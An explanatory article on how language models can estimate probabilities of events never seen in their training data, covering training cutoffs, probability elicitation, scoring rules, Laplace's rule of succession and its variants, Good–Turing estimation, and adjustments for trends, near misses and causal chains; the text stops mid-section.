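# How language models should estimate the probability of events never seen in their training data

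## What it means for an event to be absent from the training data

People ask language models for the probability of outcomes that nobody has yet observed, such as a government falling before the summer or a drug passing its trial. When similar outcomes have happened often, past cases provide a starting estimate. An *unseen event* has no occurrences in the model's training data, so the count of past cases is zero. Zero is rarely a sensible forecast, because things that have never happened before sometimes do happen, and the count alone does not show how far above zero the estimate should be.

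### Training and the cutoff

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets more probability. After enough training, a model given "Paris is the capital of" puts most of its probability on "France". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes this stage as estimating a distribution over text, where a perfect result would match how often people write each continuation. In later stages, developers instead train the model on examples of helpful replies and then reward it for single replies that score well, which shifts probability toward the best reply and away from the spread of things people write.

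The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contain nothing. The published date is only approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and that the date may cover only the first stage of training, with later stages adding a little newer information. They asked a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

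A model's own report of its cutoff is also unreliable. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the developer's stated cutoff as January 2025, the model's own answer as April 2024, and the latest measured boundary as December 2024. The release date is the only safe upper limit, and it no longer holds if the developer later adds recent news to the model's system prompt.

An event can be missing from the training data because it has not happened, because it happened after the cutoff, or because nobody recorded it in text that the developers collected. The data look the same in all three cases, but a forecast is appropriate only in the first, since better records would reveal the event in the other two.

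### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

One way to get a probability from a language model is to read the probability it assigns to an answer token. In an animal-guessing game, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has the model answer only "Yes" or "No" and rescales the probabilities of those two tokens to sum to 1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06, "No" has 0.18, and other tokens share the rest, the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.06 / 0.24, or 25%.

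Another method is to ask the model for a probability and use the number it gives. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that this is typically the only method available for commercial models reached over the internet. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) always requires a number between 0 and 1 and tells the model to use the historical frequency if it cannot answer, which is little help when that frequency is zero. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) has models answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million. Models favour round numbers even when they can choose any number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence fell mostly on multiples of five, but many unseen events should get a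 probability between 0 and 5%.

The remaining way is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the replies. If 30 replies in 1,000 are "yes", the estimate is 3%. Small samples are useless for rare events. If the model's chance of replying "yes" is one in a thousand, a hundred samples will contain no "yes" about nine times in ten.

These methods need not agree, which Wagner and Abend explain with the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The token probabilities of a model that imitates text will reflect how often people write "heads", which may be more than 60%. A model trained to give the best single answer should always output "heads", so both its token probability and its share of samples approach 100%. The correct answer is 60% only when the model is asked for the probability itself. The problem is worse for unseen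 events. If the true chance of an event is 2%, the best single answer is always "no", so counting samples gives an estimate of zero.

Wagner and Abend conclude that the stated number is the only one of these meant to estimate the right quantity, unless someone trains a separate estimator. They grant that current models often estimate it badly. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this on questions with known answers by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, so a token probability reported without its prompt is close to meaningless.

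### Five terms for making and judging forecasts

A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened per opportunity. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) report in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 12.401 billion miles of riding in 2006, a base rate of one crash per 122,000 miles.

That number depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. If the forecaster instead puts the motorcyclist in the class of all car and motorcycle travel, the same figures give one crash per 381,000 miles, about a third of the risk. Both calculations are correct, so the forecaster needs some other basis for choosing the class. Choosing a reference class is often the first step in forecasting prompts. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*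 (2025) has the model look for comparable classes of events and start from their base rates.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should happen. In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the blogger dynomight asked GPT-4, now an older model, 5,000 questions and found that events it gave a 20% chance happened 35 to 40% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Xu and colleagues observe that calibration is also not enough, because a forecaster who repeats the base rate for every case can be calibrated without telling one case from another.

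The *Brier score* of a single forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 0.6 for an event that does not happen scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and again lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for something that happens scores 0.11. The log score rises much more than the Brier score as a wrong forecast becomes more confident. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.998, while the log score is 6.9. If the event happens after a forecast of exactly zero,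 the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite.

### Four kinds of "never seen"

The American presidential election of 2028 is unseen in the weakest sense. No text records its result, but a forecaster can compute base rates from the sixty earlier elections. Most everyday forecasting questions are also about new instances of a familiar kind of event.

Suppose a railway has run a new train 10,000 times without a derailment. The event is well defined and the number of opportunities is known. That number is all the information the record contains, and 10,000 safe runs are much stronger evidence than ten that derailments are rare. A probability computed from such a record is a *zero-count estimate*. The best-known formula for one is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (s+1)/(n+2) after s occurrences in n trials.

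For other events, nobody can say how many opportunities, n, there have been. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859 and was still unproven at the start of 2026. If each year counts as an opportunity, n is more than 160. If each serious attempt at a proof counts, n is unknown because nobody recorded the number. If each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems counts, the hypothesis among them, there is already one success, because Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven. The estimate depends heavily on what is counted, and the record doesn't show which to count. A forecaster has to use other evidence, such as partial results and the people or tools now at work on the problem, and ought to give a wide range.

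Finally, some kinds of event have no name yet. In 2019 nobody could have asked about "January 6th", because the phrase was only a date. (That ignorance is hard to recreate. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they still got American politics near the top.) But someone could have asked in 2019 about a riot inside a national legislature and found precedents. A coarser description often turns an unnamed kind into a familiar one, though this makes the forecast vaguer. Where no description is available, the forecaster can only reserve some probability for outcomes they haven't listed. Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds of outcome not yet observed the *missing mass*. Someone who divides 100% among the known causes of power cuts, with no entry for "other", has set the missing mass to zero.

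### Events that are common in text and rare in the world

The problem so far has been too little text, but people can also write a great deal about an event that has never happened. A model's training data contain many stories about alien invasions, for example.

Frequency in text is a poor guide to frequency in the world, even for ordinary events. Gordon and Van Durme call this gap *reporting bias*. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Their figures also give about 0.4 web mentions for each American car crash in 2006, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. Because the web covers more than one country and one year, these ratios are meaningful only relative to each other, but they span four orders of magnitude. They attribute the bias to the way people communicate, leaving out what their listeners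 already know and reporting what will interest them.

News coverage has the same slant. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with the coverage in three large outlets. Among the 15 causes it counted, heart disease and cancer made up 56% of deaths and 7% of coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people that year, and its share of coverage in the *New York Times* was over 18,000 times its share of deaths.

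For unseen events, omissions in the training text do more harm than exaggerations. Paleka and colleagues note that newspapers rarely report that an event didn't happen when nobody expected it to. For example, no article records that a particular dam held on a particular day. Training text therefore contains many reports of events but few of the occasions when an event could have happened and didn't. A zero-count estimate has to divide by the number of those occasions.

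*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that the over-representation of unlikely events in text may lead models to predict them as often as likely ones. But models don't seem to just repeat the frequencies in their text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame some of the bias. Colours are an easy test, however, because plenty of text gives the right answer. There may be no such text for an event that has never happened.

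### Sorting five questions

| Question | Kind of "never seen" | What a forecaster can use |
|---|---|---|
| Which party will win the US presidential election of 2028? | New instance of a familiar kind | Sixty past results, polls, the economy |
| Will a woman win it? | Countable opportunities, no occurrence | Zero in sixty elections, or zero in the two where a major party nominated a woman |
| Asked in January 2026: will anyone prove the Riemann hypothesis this year? | Opportunities that nobody can count | Partial results, progress on similar problems, expert opinion |
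| Will the costliest disaster of the 2030s be of a kind on no insurer's list today? | Unnamed kind | How often older lists missed the costliest disaster of their decade |
| Will astronomers confirm a signal from an alien civilisation by 2040? | Opportunities that nobody can count, and much written about | Years of searching, how much of the sky the searches covered; none of the fiction |

The two election questions concern the same day and the same ballots, but they fall in different rows because the wording of a question determines which record applies to it. The insurers' question shows how to make a rough estimate for kinds of disaster that nobody has named yet, which is to take an old list of disasters and count the later ones of kinds that weren't on it.

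### What a news search changes

Many forecasting systems let the model search for documents while it works on an answer, which can solve the problem for events after the training cutoff. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is an open problem in training data that stop in the summer of 2026. On 19 October, a search would have found Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), about a weaker relative of the conjecture. The full proof was still an unseen event, but a forecaster had good reason to raise its probability. A mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude produced the proof on 20 November, and two bodies behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By 23 November, when Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest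 maths problem of all time* (2026) appeared, a model with search could look up the answer.

A model can find a report of an event and still forecast poorly. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that models revise their forecasts too little and unevenly when they receive news from after their cutoff. They also cite evidence that live searches return stale or fabricated pages. A fabricated page can make an event that never happened look like one that has been seen.

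If an event has never happened, a search will find no instance of it. For the train that has never derailed, a search can at best update the count of safe runs. How strongly an empty search suggests that an event didn't happen depends on how conspicuous the event would be. It is excellent evidence that there was no nuclear explosion over a city, but very weak evidence that there was no faulty valve in a provincial waterworks. Where nobody can count the opportunities for an event, a search may find partial results, as it did in October, but not the missing n. If the kind of event has no name, there are no terms to search for, and a search can add at most a count of recent surprises.

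## Estimating a probability when the event has never occurred

Suppose a town built a flood wall 80 years ago and the river has never risen over it. The observed frequency of floods is 0 in 80 years, but zero is a poor forecast for next year because the wall may still be too low for a flood that comes once in 200 years. A forecaster has to combine the record with a *prior*, an assumption about which flood probabilities were plausible before the record began. Most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same estimate when an event has happened many times, but when it has never happened, the choice of prior can change the estimate by a factor of two, and sometimes by far more.

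### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the best-known solution in 1774. He assumed that the trials are independent and that the event has the same unknown probability p in each. He also assumed that, before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is called a *uniform prior*.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the result with billiard balls. The first ball rolls along a table and stops, and the share of the table to its left represents p. Each later ball represents one year, and a ball that stops to the left of the first represents a flood. After 80 years without a flood, there are 80 balls to the right of the first. These 81 balls leave 82 gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them because every left-to-right ordering of the balls was equally likely at the start. Only the leftmost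 gap means a flood, so the probability of a flood next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same formula with calculus. If the probability of a flood in any year is p, the probability of 80 years without one is (1 − p)^80. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/81, and the same average for 81 years is 1/82. Dividing 1/82 by 1/81 gives 81/82, the probability that the 81st year has no flood given that the first 80 had none, so the probability of a flood that year is 1/82. The same calculation for s occurrences in n trials gives (s+1)/(n+2), the rule of succession.

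Multiplying 1.2% by ten slightly overestimates the probability of a flood in the next ten years, because each further year without a flood would lower the estimate for the year after it. The probability of ten years without a flood is 81/82 × 82/83 × … × 90/91, which simplifies to 81/91, so the probability of at least one flood is 10/91, or 11%.

### Other priors, and the one that returns zero

Laplace's formula amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a flood and one without. A more general version adds *a* imaginary occurrences and *b* imaginary non-occurrences, which gives (s+a)/(n+a+b). The matching prior weights each value of p in proportion to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and repeating the two averages with that weight produces the formula. If a and b are both 1, every value of p gets the same weight and the formula becomes Laplace's rule.

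When an event has never occurred in a long record of n trials, the estimate is close to a/n, where a is the number of imaginary occurrences the forecaster chooses to add. Logic doesn't determine a. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes how the English philosopher W. E. Johnson tried to assume as little as possible. Johnson supposed only that the probability of an outcome depends on how often it has occurred and on the number of trials, and not on how the other results divide among the other outcomes. He obtained a formula of the same kind, in which a can be any positive number.

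The usual alternative to Laplace's uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, which comes from the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys and sets a and b to 1/2. It is meant to fix the uniform prior's dependence on the scale used. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about its square root, but spreading belief evenly over p gives a 1% chance that p is below 0.01, while spreading it evenly over the square root gives a 10% chance. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the Jeffreys prior is supposed to come out the same whichever scale the forecaster starts from. It gives about a 6% chance that p is below 0.01, so it treats rare events as more plausible from the start than the uniform prior does. For the flood wall, it gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%, for next year and 5.7% for the next ten years.

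Setting a and b to zero does not give a valid estimate for the wall, although it looks like the most neutral choice because it adds nothing to the record. The formula becomes s/n, which is exactly zero here, but the weight on values of p near zero adds up to infinity. It remains infinite after 80 years without the event, so there is no valid distribution to average over.

Another general reason not to answer zero is that no evidence could then raise the estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A forecaster who starts with a zero probability of a flood could watch water pour over the wall and still be unable to conclude that there was a flood. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name *Cromwell's rule* to the advice to reserve 0 and 1 for what is logically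 impossible or certain, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken.

The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates for the wall differ by a factor of two, and we can't tell from the record which is better. Without other information, "about 1%" is a fair summary of both.

### The rule of three

Someone planning for the worst may care more about how high the probability could plausibly be than about the best estimate. If the yearly probability of a flood were p, the chance of 80 years without one would be (1 − p)^80. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/80, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^(−3), which is 0.0498. The *rule of three* is therefore to use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that hasn't happened in n trials. For the wall, the bound is 3.75% a year. At that probability, the chance of a flood within ten years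 would be about 32%.

The approximation is good when n is above about 30. For the wall, the exact figure is 3.7%. With a single trial, the rule gives a useless bound of 300%, while the exact bound is 95%.

The bound is hard to dispute because it uses no prior, but reporting it as the estimate is a mistake. For events like this one, it is about three times the probability that Laplace's rule gives and six times what Jeffreys's gives. It is more useful as a check on other claims. If an engineer says that the wall has a 10% chance of flooding each year, the probability of 80 years without a flood at that rate is about 1 in 4,600, so the engineer needs a good reason to think that conditions have changed.

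### When there are no natural trials

Rivers have a flood season, so a year is a reasonable trial for the wall. A coup attempt can begin on any day, so it isn't obvious whether a government's first year in office without one counts as one trial or 365. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that this choice can change the estimate a great deal. If the trials are years, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/3 (33%) for a coup attempt in the second year. If they are months, it gives 12/25 (48%), and if they are days, it gives 365/731 (about 50%).

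The answers differ, even after one quiet year, because the priors differ. Before any data, someone who counts in years gives a quiet first year a probability of 1/2, while someone who counts in days gives it 1/366. The second figure is so low because a uniform prior on the daily probability treats a coup attempt every other day as no less plausible than any other rate.

The solution is to drop the trials and put the prior on the rate, the average number of events per unit of time. If events arrive at random at a constant rate r, the probability of none in a period of length T is e^(−rT). Suppose every rate from zero upwards is equally plausible beforehand. Adding up e^(−rT) over all rates gives 1/T. If the quiet period continues for a further time t, the total is 1/(T+t). The probability that nothing happens in the next t, after nothing has happened in T, is the second total divided by the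 first, which is T/(T+t). Only the ratio of the two periods matters, so years and days give the same answer. For the government, the probability is 50%. Sevilla and Erdil reach the same formula by cutting the record into ever smaller trials and applying Laplace's rule to them.

For a long record, the choice of time unit hardly changes the estimate. For the 80-year wall, the estimated chance of a flood next year is 1.22% with yearly trials and 1.23% with either daily trials or the continuous formula, which gives 1/81.

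| Method | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency (a = b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys (a = b = 1/2) | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Laplace (a = b = 1) | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Continuous time, uniform prior on the rate | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3.75% | 32% |

The formula works badly when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. One week after a government takes office, it gives a 98% chance of a coup attempt within a year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it in such cases, and more generally where there is reason to expect a long wait. They prefer to build existing knowledge into the prior, and point to the researcher Tom Davidson's method, which keeps one imaginary occurrence and sets the starting probability from comparable cases. A short record then rightly has little effect on the estimate. If about one government in 100 faces a coup attempt in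 its first year, then a = 1 and b = 99, and the estimate for a new government is 1%. After one quiet year it is 1/101, and after 80 quiet years it is 1/180, or 0.6%.

### Kinds of event that nobody has named

All these formulas need a description of the event, so we can't apply them directly to a cause of power cuts that nobody has thought of. We can still estimate how likely the next power cut is to have a new cause.

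Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* introduces the problem with garden birds. If 58 of the first thousand birds you see are blackbirds, the obvious estimate of the chance that the next one is a blackbird is 58/1000. But if you do that for every species you've seen, the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a species you haven't seen yet, such as a nightingale that visits now and then. You therefore have to lower the estimates for the species you've seen, and the problem is to work out by how much.

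Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, presents an estimate that he credits to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. This is called the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass.

Suppose an electricity company has recorded the causes of 25 power cuts:

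| Cause | Power cuts |
|---|---|
| Storm | 9 |
| Fallen tree | 6 |
| Failed transformer | 4 |
| Vehicle hitting a pole | 2 |
| Digger cutting a cable | 1 |
| Squirrel | 1 |
| Party balloon | 1 |
| Copper thief | 1 |

Four causes appear only once, so the estimate is 4/25, or 16%. This is the share of power cuts whose cause would have been new if that cut had come last. A storm would not have been new, because there were eight others, but the digger, the squirrel, the balloon and the thief would have been.

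If a cause has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in N power cuts is N × p × (1−p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all causes, known and unknown, gives the expected number of causes seen once. Dividing by N leaves the sum of p × (1−p)^(N−1). Each term is the probability of a cause multiplied by the chance that it was absent from N − 1 power cuts, so the sum is the expected missing mass after N − 1 power cuts. The estimate therefore applies to N − 1 power cuts rather than N, but the difference rarely matters.

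It is also noisy when few kinds appear once. If the company had filed the squirrel and the balloon together under "foreign object", only two causes would have appeared once and the estimate would have been 8%. Good says that the method works better when more kinds appear once. He also gives a formula for kinds already seen, in which a kind seen r times counts as (r+1) × N(r+1)/N(r) observations, where N(r) is the number of kinds seen exactly r times. The squirrel then counts as 2 × 1/4, or half an observation, and gets a probability of 2% instead of 4%. Vehicles have caused two power cuts, but the formula gives them a probability of zero because no cause appears exactly three times. Good therefore smooths the values of N(r) before using them.

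The 16% is a total, and nothing in the sample shows how to divide it. The company knows how many causes it has seen once or twice but not how many it has never seen. The 16% could be made up of four unseen causes with a probability of 4% each, or 1,600 with a probability of 0.01% each. The Good–Turing estimate therefore gives no figure for a particular unseen cause, such as a snake in a substation. Applying Laplace's rule to the snake gives 1/27, or 3.7%. Doing the same for a drone, a kite, a solar storm and a meteorite brings the sum to 18.5%, which is more than the estimate for all unseen causes together. A forecaster who is asked about many named possibilities one at a time should check that the answers add up to no more than the total.

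An older rule comes from the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Zabell (1991) explains it in *Predicting the Unpredictable* with an urn that starts with one black ball and one coloured ball for each of t known kinds. If you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. If you draw the black ball, you put it back with a ball of a new colour. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, only one of them black, so the probability that the next draw gives a new kind is 1/(N+t+1).

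If the company knew all eight causes in advance, De Morgan's rule gives 1/34, or 3%, far below 16%. The rule ignores how often new causes have been turning up, which Good–Turing relies on. But if you treat the flood wall's record as 80 observations of a single kind, "quiet year", no kind appears exactly once, so Good–Turing gives a missing mass of zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. De Morgan's rule, with one known kind, gives 1/82, the same as Laplace's. Good–Turing therefore suits a varied record with many rare kinds and shouldn't be used on a uniform one.

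### The sunrise problem

Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) contains the most ridiculed use of the rule of succession. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Anyone who knows some astronomy would put the odds far higher, and the rule looks even worse over longer periods. Zabell calculates that it gives only a 56% probability that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

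Laplace made the same objection himself in his next sentence, writing that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Richard Price, who had used the sunrise in 1764 to explain the work of Thomas Bayes, imagined a person newly arrived in the world who knew nothing else about it. The rule measures the evidence from repetition alone. De Morgan called its results "merely minima, which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". That is true of the sun, where all the other knowledge supports another sunrise, but not in general. Someone who learns that a forest above the town has been felled should raise the estimate for the flood wall.

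A more technical reply is that the problem lies in the prior. A uniform prior gives zero probability to the event being impossible, and no number of quiet years can raise it. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 50% chance that the wall floods at least once in the next 81 years, and the chance approaches 100% over longer periods. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a remedy that Haldane, a British biologist, proposed in 1932. He gave a probability of 1/2 to the event never happening, and spread the other half evenly over the possible values of p. Eighty quiet years are certain if a flood is impossible, but have a probability of only 1/81 if p is uniform. The record is therefore 81 times as likely if a flood is impossible, which raises the probability of impossibility from 1/2 to 81/82. The estimate for next year is the remaining 1/82 multiplied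 by Laplace's 1/82, or 0.015%. Haldane's rule gives about one chance in 3.3 trillion that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow.

This makes the answer depend heavily on a number that isn't in the record. If the initial probability that a flood is impossible is 1%, the formula of Wagenmakers and colleagues gives 0.67% for next year. At 10% the estimate is 0.12%, and at 50% it is 0.015%. A forecaster should therefore have a specific reason, such as a physical law, before giving much weight to the idea that an event is impossible. A river can always rise higher than it has before, so for a flood wall Laplace's or Jeffreys's figure is a better starting estimate than Haldane's.

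### Trials that are not alike

The rule of succession assumes that trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same results is equally probable. Zabell points out that sunrises are not exchangeable. It is very unlikely that the sun will rise tomorrow but not the day after, and much less likely that it will fail to rise tomorrow and then rise the day after.

Rathmanner and Hutter repeat an old example in which the mistake is easier to see. A ten-year-old has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives them a 1/12 chance of dying in the next year. An 80-year-old has survived 80 out of 80, so their chance is 1/82. The order is backwards, because the risk of death changes with age. The 80-year-old has exactly the same record as the flood wall. Nothing in the arithmetic distinguishes the two, and the forecaster has to know that people age in a way that the formula ignores.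 (Walls age too, and rivers change, so the wall's figure needs adjusting for changed conditions.)

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used this limitation to defend the method. He proved that someone who judges a long series of trials to be exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to be close to past ones once the record is long enough. This holds for almost any prior. A critic can still dispute whether the trials are exchangeable, but calculation can't settle that because it depends on the rivers or people being studied.

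### The choice of record

Even when the trials are alike, a forecaster may have several records to choose from. Suppose there are 50 similar walls on similar rivers, each 80 years old, and four of them have flooded once. That makes 4 floods in 4,000 wall-years, and the rule of succession gives 5/4,002, or 0.12% a year. But if farmers upstream drained a marsh 12 years ago, the forecaster may decide to count only the years since then. The record is then 0 floods in 12 years, and the estimate is 1/14, or 7% a year, nearly 60 times the first estimate.

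No formula chooses the reference class, but a forecaster can combine several records. The other walls can supply the prior, as comparable governments did for coups. Setting a = 1 and b = 799 gives a starting probability of 1/800, about the same as the other walls' figure, and the town's 80 quiet years lower it to 1/880, or 0.11%. If the walls are similar, this is a much better estimate than 1.2%. We can learn little about such small risks from a single wall, because it would very probably survive 80 years whether its yearly risk were 0.1% or 0.01%.

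Discarding the 68 years of records from before the marsh was drained moves the estimate towards 50%, whether or not draining it made floods more likely. If draining did raise the risk, it is better to estimate by how much than to accept whatever increase results from using a shorter record.

### How the alternatives are split

Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives every event a probability of 1/2. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should therefore give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true. The 1/2 depends on dividing the possibilities into two, and they can often be divided in other ways.

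With t possible outcomes instead of two, Laplace's rule becomes (s+1)/(n+t). Suppose the forecaster classifies each year as "no flood", "flood from rain" or "flood from melting snow". Each kind of flood gets a probability of 1/83, and together they get 2.4%, twice the earlier answer. If the forecaster lists ten causes of flooding, the total rises to 10/91, or 11%, even though the flood record is the same. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the same problem with ravens, where recording non-black birds as either white or coloured changes the conclusion about how many are black.

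This is a practical risk for anyone who asks a language model for probabilities, because the wording of the question may determine how many alternatives the model considers. One remedy is to estimate the total probability first, then divide it among the causes. For the wall, this means assigning 1.2% to a flood of any kind and dividing that 1.2% among ten causes.

The statistician Peter Walley proposed to report a range instead. In his model, which lecture slides from NC State (2022) describe, the forecaster fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, but allows every possible way of dividing them among the outcomes. For an outcome that has never occurred in n trials, the estimate runs from 0 to s/(n+s). With two imaginary years, as in Laplace's rule, the range for the wall is 0 to 2.4%, and it stays the same however many causes the forecaster lists. However, the lower end is always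 zero, so the range never rules out that the event is practically impossible. Someone who needs a single number still has to use knowledge from outside the record to choose one within the range.

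## Adjusting for trends, causes and changed conditions

A zero-count estimate treats every year in the record as equally good evidence about next year. That assumption fails for the flood wall once farmers drain a marsh upstream, and it was never true for most questions about technology. There are several ways to correct the estimate, all of which require knowledge beyond the count.

### Which years belong in the record

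Suppose a power company built a dam above the town 20 years ago. The town has gone 80 years without a flood from a burst dam, but for 60 of those years there was no dam to burst. Those years tell us nothing about the dam. The record is 0 in 20, and the rule of succession gives 1/22, or 4.5% a year, where the full 80 years would have given 1.2%. (Records from other dams would bring both figures down a long way.)

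In the marsh, by contrast, the river could already flood before the farmers drained it, so the 68 earlier years are still evidence. A forecaster should drop the years in which the event was impossible and give less weight to those in which it was only less likely.

### Letting the rate follow a driver

To set those weights, we can assume that the event's rate is proportional to something measurable, called its *driver*. For example, crashes on a road might rise in proportion to traffic. The continuous-time formula for zero counts still works if we replace years with amounts of the driver. If the driver totaled X over the record and will total x over the forecast period, the probability of at least one event is x/(X+x).

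Suppose a hydrologist judges that draining the marsh doubled the rate of floods. Each of the 68 earlier years then counts as 1 and each of the 12 later years as 2, for a total of 92. Next year also counts as 2, which brings the total to 94. The estimate is therefore 2/94, or 2.1%, well below the 7% that came from discarding the earlier years.

When the driver grows fast, a longer record of zeros hardly lowers the formula's estimate. If the driver doubles every year, next year's amount is about as large as all past years' combined, so the estimate is 50% however long the record is. With growth of 10% a year, a long record gives 9%. The estimate's accuracy then depends almost entirely on whether the chance of the event really is proportional to the driver. For example, the computing power that companies use for AI has grown very quickly, but the chance of proving a theorem might follow its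 logarithm, which grows much more slowly.

### Near misses

Near misses can help a model estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Suppose the river has risen to within half a metre of the top of the wall four times in 80 years, without going over. Along the 50 similar walls, rivers rose that high 40 times and went over four times, or once in ten. The rule of succession puts the chance of another such rise next year at 5/82, so the chance of the river going over is about a tenth of that, or 0.6%. This is higher than the 0.11% estimated from the other walls' flood record alone, because this river comes close to the top about five times as often as theirs.

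Forecasters should define a near miss before counting any, because choosing between a margin of ten centimetres and one of a metre afterwards could raise or lower the estimate. Near misses also have to share a cause with the event, so four high tides would be little evidence about the chance of a dam bursting.

### Splitting an event into steps

Many unseen events are chains of things that have each happened before. The probability that A, B and C all happen is

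P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

For the dam, suppose the chance that heavy rain fills the reservoir in a given year is 10%. If it does, the chance that the gates jam is 5%, and if both happen, the chance that the dam gives way is 20%. The chance that all three happen is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1% a year. Nobody has seen this dam burst, but engineers have seen full reservoirs and jammed gates, so most of the calculation uses observed frequencies.

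It is easy to overlook that the probability of the gates jamming, which is multiplied by the probability of the storm, must be the probability given that storm. If the gates jam 1% of the time in ordinary weather but 5% of the time in a storm that also cuts their power, using the ordinary figure makes the product five times too low.

Errors of this kind grow with the number of steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast by FutureSearch, an AI forecasting system, on whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast was 7%, with the explanation that every part of a "conjunctive chain of requirements" had to succeed: the biology, the project's timetable, public adoption and the measurement of the result. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

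Multiplying four steps at 50% each would give about the same answer, 6%. But suppose there is an even chance that AI transforms medicine before 2040, and that each step has a 90% chance of success if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all four succeed rises to 33%, because they tend to succeed or fail together. FutureSearch's explanation mentioned AI only to say that the target was extraordinarily high without "transformative AI acceleration". The invented numbers in this example show how far a shared cause can move the product, but not that 7% was wrong.

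Caution about each step has a similar effect. If twelve steps each have a 95% chance, the product is 54%. A forecaster who lowers every step to 85%, a seemingly small change, gets 14%. The chain also leaves out any route to the event that the forecaster didn't think of. A safer method is to use three or four steps, estimate each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, add some probability for other routes, and compare the product with a direct estimate. Listing more steps lowers the estimate, unlike listing more causes of a flood, which raised the total in the previous section.

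### Averaging over rival models

When we can't tell which model of the situation is right, we can weight their answers:

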